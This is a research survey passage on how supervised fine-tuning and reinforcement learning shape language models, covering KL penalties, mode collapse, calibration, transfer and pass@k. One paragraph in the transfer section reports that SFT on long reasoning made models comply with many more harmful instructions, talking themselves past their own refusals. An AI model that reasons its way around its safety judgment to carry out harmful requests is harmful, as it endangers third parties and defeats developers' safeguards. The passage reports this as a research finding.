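A KL penalty brings in the supervised signal only indirectly, through a starting model that learnt from text. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the trade-off that the formula predicts. The model's answers grew less varied throughout training without a penalty, while adding one preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. The paper also reports that the penalty does most harm when the starting model is weak, because it holds down the probability of correct steps that were unlikely under that model.

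A forward KL penalty protects more alternatives than a reverse one, which can be a disadvantage when a problem has one right answer, because most of those alternatives are wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that reverse KL gave better results in mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more varied than the problems required.

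InstructGPT, in 2022, was an early model trained with both a KL penalty and a supervised term. Reward training had lowered its scores on public tests such as reading comprehension, so Ouyang and colleagues added gradients from ordinary pretraining text to the reward updates. This largely reversed the declines and hardly changed how labellers rated the answers. Raising the KL coefficient a hundredfold did not fully reverse the declines, and it reduced the reward considerably.

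These results match the X and Y calculation, but the two signals were also easier to combine here. The pretraining text differed from the graded prompts, so the signals seldom affected the same answer. The supervised term could preserve reading comprehension while the reward determined how the model replied to users.

### Joint objectives

Methods from 2025 and 2026 often apply both signals to the same problems, where they can conflict directly. In all three rows of the table above, training on the plain sum of the two signals scored higher than SFT but lower than GRPO, which uses the reward alone. The sum's gain over SFT was a third to a half of GRPO's.

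The two signals may have conflicted partly over length. DeepSeek-R1's solutions are correct but long, and the models could write at most 4,000 or 6,000 tokens per answer, so training on those solutions may have held the models back by pulling them towards answers that did not always fit. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B gave extremely long answers after SFT, and that its answers became much shorter once GRPO began.

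*SRFT* reports a preliminary experiment in which a single stage with both objectives trained more efficiently than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, however, the sum of the two objectives improved most slowly of all. The best weight probably depends on how well the dataset suits the model, which would explain why so many methods adjust it during training.

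*SuperRL* (2025) uses the simplest rule. The model follows the policy gradient if at least one rollout for a prompt earns a reward, and trains on the given solution if every rollout fails. The reward therefore determines the update wherever it provides any information. The supervised loss is used mainly on hard problems, and gradually drops out as the model improves. The paper reports better results than with reinforcement learning alone, whether rewards were frequent or rare.

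Other methods change the balance more smoothly. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adapts the ratio of the two losses during training, and *AMFT* (2025) learns the balance. BRIDGE is meant to learn which supervised updates help the reward. At each step, it updates the model with a weighted sum of both gradients and trains a copy on the reward alone. The two models share a small LoRA matrix, which is trained to keep the supervised loss low and to increase the jointly trained model's reward relative to the copy's.

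BRIDGE had the highest average for all three models. When the LoRA matrix was not trained, its score on Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 49.9 to 40.3 per cent, almost exactly the same as the plain sum. But its lead over other methods comes partly from small tests. On the same model it beat the next best method, CHORD, by 4.0 points, and half of that came from solving four more of the 40 problems on AMC23. On MATH500, the largest of the tests with a single standard format, SFT followed by GRPO scored slightly higher than BRIDGE, at 80.4 per cent against 79.0. From this comparison, I think a fixed sum is a poor choice on these problems, but I can't tell which adaptive method is best.

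### Loss of variety

If reward training favours a few answers, models should become less varied. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and giving both the same reward. Across a range of KL penalties and random seeds, all but one run ended with a model that always gave the same number. That number was usually 1, which the model already favoured before training.

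This is more collapse than their theory predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s at any β, so some 2s should have survived unless that ratio was extreme. The objective cannot be the only cause. In the earlier three-token example, small policy-gradient steps steadily increased the probability of the likelier of two correct answers, and the same could have happened here. A weak penalty corrects this only slowly, because the model rarely samples the answer that is disappearing.

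Dymetman adds another cause, the limits of what a model can represent. He studied sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and called a sequence valid if its first and last tokens were the same. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The model being trained had access only to the previous token, so it had to choose the last token without access to the first. It could produce valid sequences reliably only by repeating itself.

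At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on one of them. Filtering the starting model for valid sequences would have given an entropy of about 2.0 nats, but the trained model's entropy at the lowest β was 0.04 nats. Even a model that could represent the filtered distribution collapsed at low β when it started from the base model, which again suggests that the result depends on the course of training as well as on the distribution being aimed for.

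Training with the forward KL avoids this collapse, but many of the model's outputs are still invalid. When Dymetman fitted the same limited model to the filtered distribution this way, it kept its variety, but only 39 per cent of its sequences were valid, up from about 35 per cent before training. When a model cannot represent everything in the target, training it to match the target spreads probability over mistakes, while training it to maximise reward makes it lose some correct answers.

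On open-ended requests, whether variety falls depends on how one measures it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts from real conversations. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while the variety of word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

Their remedy, called MARA, changes the reward. Among the sampled answers above a quality threshold, it picks the one that the starting model found likeliest, z, and gives every good answer y the reward

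r(z) + β log [π₀(z) / π₀(y)]

The bonus for unlikely answers cancels π₀ in the formula for the optimum, so all good answers become equally likely. The bonus can be very small. If the starting model gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and 2 a probability of 0.1, then at β = 0.01 the answer 2 needs a bonus of only 0.022. In many runs with this change, the model learnt to give both numbers about equally often. On the conversation prompts, the version of MARA with a forward-KL penalty produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer. Its average score from a second reward model that was not used in training was 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO.

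*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the model's probability of producing it. This makes reward training a matching method, as the same factor does for SFT. If outcome X earns a reward of 0.7 and outcome Y earns 0.3, ordinary reward training leads to X alone, but with the division the optimum is 70 per cent X and 30 per cent Y. The method still has to sample an outcome before rewarding it, so it can't recover outcomes that the model has stopped producing.

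Supervised training can also supply variety before reward training starts. RRV and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B write up to 64 correct solutions to each of about 7,100 school-level problems, prompting it with different strategies such as working backwards. They trained the model on these solutions and then applied GRPO. On pass@64, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 64 answers is correct, the model scored 2.85 points higher than with GRPO alone on MATH-500 and 5.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME competition. Training on several solutions per question helped more than training on a larger number of questions with one solution each. The supervised loss trains a model to match whatever variety the text has, so SFT on a single style of solution would narrow a model too.

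BRIDGE, which uses the supervised text throughout training, also preserved more variety than GRPO. With 32 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-3B solved 30 per cent of the problems after BRIDGE and 20 per cent after GRPO, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

### Calibration

The two aims also differ in what the model's probabilities mean. A model that matches text well tends to be calibrated, meaning its probabilities agree with how often it is right. Korbak and colleagues give this as one reason to preserve the whole distribution even when a user needs only one answer, because calibration lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

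Suppose a model faces many questions that look alike to it, and X is the right answer to 70 per cent of them and Y to the rest. The calibrated probabilities are 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y. Sampling answers with these probabilities is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time, while always answering X is right 70 per cent of the time. Reward therefore pushes the probability of X towards 1, which makes the model more accurate but less calibrated. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the optimal probability of X is 99.2 per cent, although X is still right for only 70 per cent of the questions.

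In the best-known measurement, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between the model's probabilities and its actual accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after further training that included reinforcement learning. An earlier Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that dividing the raw scores by a single constant, the temperature, removed much of the miscalibration seen after training on human preferences. The KL formula suggests why this can work. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the gap between the raw scores of X and Y by 5.9 for questions where X is right 60 per cent of the time and by 5.7 where X is right 70 per cent of the time, so dividing by one constant nearly undoes both changes.

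More recently, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong grades worsened calibration in reasoning models. Their remedy has the model state a confidence c, between 0 and 1, after its answer. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared difference between c and that grade. If the answer is right with probability p, the average penalty is

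p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c equals p. For an answer that is right 70 per cent of the time, claiming certainty costs 0.30 on average and claiming 70 per cent costs 0.21. Models trained this way became better calibrated without losing accuracy. The penalty makes matching the best way to maximise the reward, but only for the stated confidence. The probabilities of the answers themselves can still move towards certainty.

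## Whether skills learned from reward transfer better

A model trained on mathematics may also get better at science or programming, which researchers call transfer. Transfer differs from forgetting, because a model can keep all its old abilities without gaining anything outside the training task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave a widespread view its slogan. Three later studies dispute this view, mostly by changing the SFT data.

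### Changed rules and changed pictures

Chu and colleagues used a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. The prompt stated the rule each time. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets, one action at a time. During training it gave its actions as compass directions such as "north", and in the test it had to use terms such as "left" or "slightly right" instead.

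Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. Two more tests kept the same rules but changed the images. In one, a model trained on cards in black suits had to read cards in red suits. In the other, a model trained on routes in New York had to follow 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

All runs started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after a first round of SFT. The researchers then continued with either more SFT on expert answers or reinforcement learning with PPO, and compared the two at equal estimated computation. The table gives percentage scores under the changed conditions. For navigation with changed rules, the score is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

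| Test | Before | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, new commands | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

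SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning under the training conditions, except on cards shown as images, where none of ten further SFT runs with other settings exceeded 30 per cent. So in most cases the difference between the methods appeared when the conditions changed.

The direction of the effect is the same in every row, but its size varies widely. The scores for new cities match 3, 2 and 14 routes out of 18, so SFT apparently lost only one route there. With images and new commands, neither method completed more than 1 per cent of whole routes. On the text cards, reinforcement learning gained only 3.5 points, and the gain depended on letting the model try several times, with a message from the checking program after each failure. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the score under the new rule by 0.48 points with one attempt and by 5.99 with ten.

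The SFT answers contained no failed attempts and no such messages, so the model practised using them only during reinforcement learning. To test whether this mattered, the researchers ran SFT on text that did include errors and messages. Performance under the new rule still fell. They concluded that the memorising comes from SFT itself and not from its data, but one variation of the data is weak evidence for such a general claim.

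They also found that reinforcement learning improved the model's reading of the cards, which they describe as a by-product of better generalisation. But their grader deducted 1.5 points whenever the model misread a card, so the reward trained this skill directly.

Reinforcement learning failed in every run on the card game that skipped the first round of SFT. The base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the grader could not extract a formula, so there was no success to reinforce. Too much SFT was also harmful. When a model was already getting fewer than 1 per cent of steps right under the new commands, reinforcement learning did not restore its performance. The right-hand column of the table therefore describes a moderate amount of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Other base models may not need the SFT stage, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed.

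### Right moves in the wrong words

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suggest that the model keeps the skill but stops following the instructions, which would explain the fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent more simply than a loss of the skill would. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid.

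Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer puzzles with "up", "down", "left" or "right". It scored 98 per cent with these commands and zero when the prompt replaced them with the numbers 1 to 4. In another test, the prompt asked for numbers but the grader accepted only the old words. The model scored 93 per cent, because it had found the right moves but written them in the words used in its training text.

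This result is unsurprising given the supervised loss. If every training prompt contains the same sentence about commands, that sentence does not help predict the answer, and the model can ignore it without increasing its loss. Reward does not train the model to use a fixed sentence either. Reinforcement learning probably did better because it did less to disturb the model's existing habit of following instructions. A further experiment by Lin and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Penalties that kept SFT close to the starting model helped with new commands, though less than changing the data did.

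That change was to vary the prompts. For Sokoban, each training example assigned four random words to the four directions. For the cards, the prompts used many different values for the face cards. Separately, the researchers replaced bare answers with written reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Training | Sokoban, training commands | Numbered commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, training rule | Face cards as 11, 12, 13 |
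|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 |
| The same with varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 7 |
| SFT on written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 86 |
| The same with varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 89 |
| Brief SFT, then GRPO | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of the renamed commands, but they only raised the score from 6 to 7 per cent on the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, which counts face cards as 11, 12 and 13. That rule also brings in numbers the model never had to combine in training, and written reasoning helped with it. Fixed instructions therefore explain only part of the original result. The lack of worked reasoning in the SFT text explains more of it, at least in the card game.

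These results don't establish that SFT beats reward. The written reasoning used for SFT came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with the wrong answers removed, so the SFT results also depend on reward training. Lin and colleagues also chose which checkpoints to report by their average score on these same tests, and they give no separate results for reward training with varied prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reinforcement learning reached only 43 per cent on Sokoban under the training commands, so its low scores on the variants mostly reflect a failure to learn the original task. On one hard variant, the game with five cards, the same model scored 37 per cent after reinforcement learning and at most 23 per cent after SFT.

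### The drop and the recovery

SFT on long worked solutions can look bad only because the researchers stopped training early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, all of which reached the correct final answer. They made eight passes over the data (640 steps) and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent except for the last column. GPQA-Diamond tests science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests instruction following.

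| Step | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After one pass through the training data, at step 80, mathematics scores had improved greatly, science and programming scores had improved slightly, and instruction following had got worse. A researcher who stopped there would report that SFT does not transfer. After eight passes, scores on every test in the table were above their starting points. In the paper's main comparison, the GPQA-Diamond score rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent, but the paper's other tables list the untrained model at 41.8, so the gain is between 19 and 22 points.

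During the drop, many answers probably ended before they reached a conclusion. At step 20, the model wrote an average of 23,300 tokens per science question (last column), against a limit of 32,768. It had picked up the length of the solutions before it could use their methods. Ren and colleagues show a geometry problem on which the model at step 40 repeats itself until it reaches the limit. At step 640, it makes an arithmetic error on the same problem, finds it by solving the problem a second way, and corrects it.

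Longer training helped only when the text was suitable and the model was capable. Training on only the final write-ups, with the reasoning removed, brought the GPQA-Diamond score to 48.3 per cent. With human solutions of uneven quality from the NuminaMath collection, the score fell to 38.4. Long solutions to a simple arithmetic game brought it to 53.0. The game contains no science, so the model must have learned general habits from it, such as trying another route and checking a result. Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse when trained on the same mathematics data, and they kept writing very long answers.

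The same habits carried over to requests the model should refuse, so broad transfer is not always desirable. In all three models tested, SFT on long reasoning substantially raised the share of 300 harmful instructions that the model carried out. SFT on the final write-ups alone raised it much less. Ren and colleagues also counted answers in which the model talks itself into complying, for instance by calling a request educational. For the 14-billion-weight model, these made up 6.3 per cent of answers before SFT, 31.0 per cent after SFT on write-ups and 67.3 per cent after SFT on long reasoning. They hypothesise that the model learns to keep looking for a way round any obstacle, and treats its own refusal as one.

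The same paper compares SFT with GRPO on the same prompts, with the same batch size, length limit and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results elsewhere were mixed. The researchers do not draw a general conclusion, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. The comparison also calls for caution because the SFT model learned from solutions by a model more than twice its size, while the GRPO model had only its own attempts and their grades.

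### Matching the number of answers

GRPO with eight rollouts trains a model on eight answers per problem, while SFT may have only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied SFT with the same number. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics. Before this training, the model averaged 33.8 per cent on the benchmarks, and GRPO raised the average to 43.8 per cent.

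The answers used for SFT came from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model that had just finished GRPO. The table gives the average over the twelve tests. In the best mixture, 70 per cent of the answers came from the GRPO model in the first row and 90 per cent in the second.

| SFT data | Qwen3-14B's answers | GRPO model's answers | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per prompt, about 15,000 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
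| As many answers as GRPO had rollouts, about 138,000 | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

Training on an intermediate set of about 39,600 answers, sized to match only the correct rollouts in the GRPO run, gave results slightly below GRPO's. When Hou and colleagues kept only the 10,000 or so prompts that the model had solved at least once during GRPO, general reasoning improved over the set of 15,000, even though the new set was smaller. GRPO makes this selection automatically, since a prompt on which every rollout fails gives no update. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images, attributes part of reward's advantage to this kind of filtering, which favours problems of medium difficulty, and proposes filtering SFT data in a similar way.

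More computation alone does not explain the increase, because several passes over fewer answers, with about the same amount of computation, gave lower scores outside mathematics than one pass over the full set. Ren and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. With 640 steps and small batches, their model scored 59.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond after eight passes over 2,500 examples, but only 46.8 per cent after one pass over 20,000. The two results may be compatible. The large set of Hou and colleagues had about eight different answers to each prompt, so their model also trained on every problem repeatedly, with a new solution each time.

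The researchers attribute the benefit to rarer solution methods. They used another model to label the methods in each answer, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction. The GRPO model's set contained 101 methods with one answer per prompt and 132 with eight. When the rarest methods were left out of the set, the model trained on it used those methods 40 times instead of 108 in its correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. That experiment didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the rarest methods contributed to the scores.

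A theorem in the same paper covers a one-layer network with several correct answers to each question. With reward training, the network learns all of them equally, while with SFT it learns only those that are common enough in the text. But the proof assumes that the network starts with no preference among the correct answers. In the earlier three-token example, where one correct answer started out more likely, policy-gradient training widened the gap.

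The evidence that SFT overtook reinforcement learning is weak, and it is safer to treat the two as tied. SFT's lead is 0.6 points, which is about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of test questions alone, and each score comes from a single training run. The researchers also picked the best mixture by its score on these tests. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 per cent and GRPO scored 42.5 per cent.

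The tie also depends on reward, because nine tenths of the text in the winning mixture came from a model that had already learnt from reward on the same problems. With the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT stayed 7 points behind GRPO. A supervised loss can therefore pass on skills learnt from reward, which counts against any theory that the loss itself prevents transfer. The experiment does not show that SFT could have produced those skills without reward training. The recipe does not help a developer who wants the cheaper method, because it starts with a complete GRPO run.

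About 71 per cent of the answers in the large sets were wrong, and the supervised loss trained the model to write them. Oddly, replacing about 10,000 of them with correct ones only changed the average from 43.7 to 43.4. Two larger models judged 82 and 91 per cent of the reasoning in the wrong answers to be sound, which may be why those answers did no harm. Or the model may have been learning something that hardly depends on correctness, such as how to set out an answer.

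### Better reasoning or a readable answer

MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so blind guessing earns about 10 per cent. Hou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 per cent before further training and 1.1 per cent after SFT on one answer per prompt from Qwen3-14B, although the SFT model solved 75 per cent of MATH500. Most of its MMLU-Pro answers must have been unusable to the scoring program, since lack of knowledge would not put a model that capable at mathematics so far below chance. The answers may have been in the wrong form or run past the length limit.

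GRPO gained an average of 10 points across twelve tests, but nearly nine tenths of that gain came from four of them: MMLU-Pro, its variant MMLU-Pro+, the planning test ACPBench, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks on which the untrained model scored 10.9 per cent. Leaving out these four tests changes the averages considerably. All the SFT models here were trained on one answer per prompt.

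| Model | All 12 tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests | Without all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8 | 37.5 | 42.6 |
| GRPO | 43.8 | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| SFT, best mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| SFT, GRPO model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 | 41.2 |

Before any matching of rollouts, GRPO outscored the best SFT mixture by 3.7 points, but by only 0.2 points when the two MMLU-Pro tests are excluded. Most of the gap that the larger datasets had to close therefore came from two tests on which SFT models scored near or below chance. With all four tests excluded, GRPO gained only 1.7 points over the untrained model.

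Some reasoning may still have transferred despite these figures. The eight remaining tests include short questions about everyday physics and school science, on which long reasoning may not help much, and GRPO raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 22.7 to 30.3 per cent. A model that learns from mathematics problems to finish its answers in a usable form also benefits on other tasks, but this is a different skill from better reasoning, and a few examples can teach it.

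Format is a less likely explanation for the gains that Ren and colleagues report. Before training, their model already scored 61.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro, so it could mostly answer in the required form, and its GPQA-Diamond score then kept rising for hundreds of steps. In the card game and the navigation task, both methods started from a model that had already learned the format through a round of SFT. More SFT then tied the model too closely to the old format.

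### What to hold equal

The four studies disagree partly because each of them holds something different equal.

| Comparison | Held equal | Left unequal | Better transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, estimated compute | Practice with repeated attempts, author of the text | Reward |
| Lin and colleagues | Base models and tasks | Prompts, amount of written reasoning, compute | SFT, in most tests |
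| Ren and colleagues | Prompts, number of updates | Compute, help from a larger model | SFT, on reasoning |
| Hou and colleagues, one answer per prompt | Prompts | Number of answers | Reward |
| Hou and colleagues, 138,000 answers | Prompts, number of answers, cost of the updates | Cost of producing the answers | Tie |

Matching prompts suits a developer with a limited stock of problems, but the result then depends on where the SFT solutions come from. When a larger model wrote them, SFT came out ahead in one study and behind in another. Matching rollouts removes the advantage that reward training gets from using more text, so it is the best of the three controls for studying the training signal. Matching compute is the practical standard, provided all the compute is counted. Chu and colleagues included the compute used to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. A full account of the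 matched-rollout experiment would have to include the GRPO run that produced the SFT text in SFT's total.

None of these controls separates the grade from the text. An experiment that did so would start from one base model, after a brief SFT stage that teaches only the answer format, and train copies of it on the same prompts with varied instructions. The copies would differ in one respect at a time:

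| Training | Text | If it transfers less well than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own fresh answers, right and wrong | |
| RFT with fresh samples | The model's own fresh answers, right only | Negative weights on wrong answers help |
| SFT on saved answers | The correct answers from the GRPO run | Fresh text from the current model helps |
| SFT on human solutions | As many correct answers, written by people | Text that reward training has shaped helps |

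Each copy should train past any early drop, with several random seeds, and the researchers should compare the copies both at equal accuracy on the training problems and at equal compute. They should report separately the share of answers that the scoring program could read and the share that were right. If the first three copies transferred equally well and the last did worse, the advantage would lie in the text that reward training produces, and SFT on that text could provide it too. If only the GRPO copy transferred better, and its answers were as readable as the others', the result would give the claim that skills learned from reward transfer better the support it has lacked so far.

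## Whether reward adds abilities or selects among those already there

A policy gradient can reinforce only the answers a model samples, while supervised loss can train it on answers it would never have written. Some researchers conclude that reward training only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Others think reward training can build abilities the model lacked.

It is hard to say which abilities a model lacks, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any model could in principle write any answer. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out, however, that many correct answers are so improbable that nobody will ever see the model produce them. Experiments can therefore only test whether reward training lets a model solve problems that the starting model fails to solve in a large but practical number of attempts.

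### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For a problem with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and researchers average this over a set of problems. A pass rate of 1 per cent gives a pass@100 of 63 per cent. To estimate pass@k, they draw n rollouts, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible selections of k rollouts would include a correct one:

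1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct rollouts out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79 per cent.

One model can have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@k when k is large. Suppose a starting model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and reward training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But the trained model's average pass@k can never exceed 50 per cent, because it never solves the second problem. The starting model overtakes it at 14 attempts and reaches 99.7 per cent at 256.

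### The case for selection

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, it compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, with the versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained with GRPO. The largest k was 128 on tests such as MATH500 and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, at values of k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and for questions about images.

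They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and tested it on 821 others. The scores are in per cent:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

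Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled while pass@256 slowly fell. But one of the six algorithms compared, Reinforce++, ended with a pass@256 about half a point above the base model's on the training problems, the new problems and MATH500. These results suggest that moderate reward training left the range of problems the model could solve roughly unchanged, and that long training on the same 2,000 problems narrowed it.

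Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The pass@k curves showed the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

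The solved problems also overlapped almost completely. The smallest Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar check on 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model answered wrongly before reward training and correctly afterwards. With 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29.

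Yue and colleagues attribute the base model's lead at large k to poor exploration during training. A program can learn Go by reinforcement learning starting from random moves, but random tokens almost never form a solution, so a language model has to rely on its pretraining to produce sensible answers. That pretraining also keeps it from trying unusual ones. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher.

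Supervised training on a stronger model's text did not have this limit. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared the methods more closely by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8 per cent and SFT 36.0 per cent with one attempt, but with 256 attempts SFT scored 66.9 per cent and DAPO 55.2 per cent.

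### Choosing between known methods

In a 2026 experiment, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model knew before reward training. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems modulo 11, with scrambled names for the numbers. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. Working forwards suits the former and working backwards the latter. SFT taught the model one method or both on problems with two to five operations, and GRPO then used problems with six to nine. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems, in per cent:

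| Methods taught by SFT | All problems, before GRPO | All problems, after GRPO | Find the result, after GRPO | Find the start, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 57.0 | 58.3 | 99.3 | 11.0 |
| Backwards | 24.5 | 50.8 | 11.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 94.1 |

The model that knew both methods learned to choose the method that suited each problem within about 40 steps. Reward training also improved how well models carried out a method. The model that knew only the backward method solved 38.9 per cent of the problems suited to that method before GRPO and 96.0 per cent afterwards. This improvement required training on harder problems, since GRPO on problems with two to five operations slightly lowered the accuracy of both single-method models.

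No model invented the method it had not learnt. On problems that did not suit its method, each single-method model stayed near 11 per cent, barely above the 9 per cent expected from random guessing. The grader therefore rewarded about one rollout in nine on these problems, but most of those successes were probably luck, and reinforcing a lucky guess does not help with the next problem. Pass@k would not show this failure, because random guessing would score 99.8 per cent at k = 64.

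### The case for addition

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 method that runs GRPO for much longer than usual. It uses several techniques to keep the answers varied, including a KL penalty with a periodically updated reference model. Its developers argue that prolonged training enables the model to solve problems that the starting model cannot solve even with many attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this claim on about 3,400 questions with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each.

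Prolonged training did add some abilities, mainly on puzzles. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Sampling luck produces some gains and some losses, but it would not explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one. Total losses also exceeded total gains for every other reward-trained model tested.

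Selection can still matter a great deal in practice. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent. The model could solve every puzzle within 2,048 attempts both before and after this training, but few users would sample that many answers, and fewer could identify a correct one.

The curves do not always cross, either. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the trained version of a 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead on AIME at every k tested. On Zebra Puzzle, a synthetic logic task that pretraining text probably covers less well than mathematics, reward training widened the range of solvable problems for both model sizes tested.

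### How a negligible answer becomes common

Many small changes in probability can multiply into a large one. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly half the time. It writes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the solution appears in 12 per cent of attempts. Because the model almost never finds the full solution at first, rewarding only full solutions can't start this process, but giving partial credit or rewarding easier problems that require a few of the same choices can.

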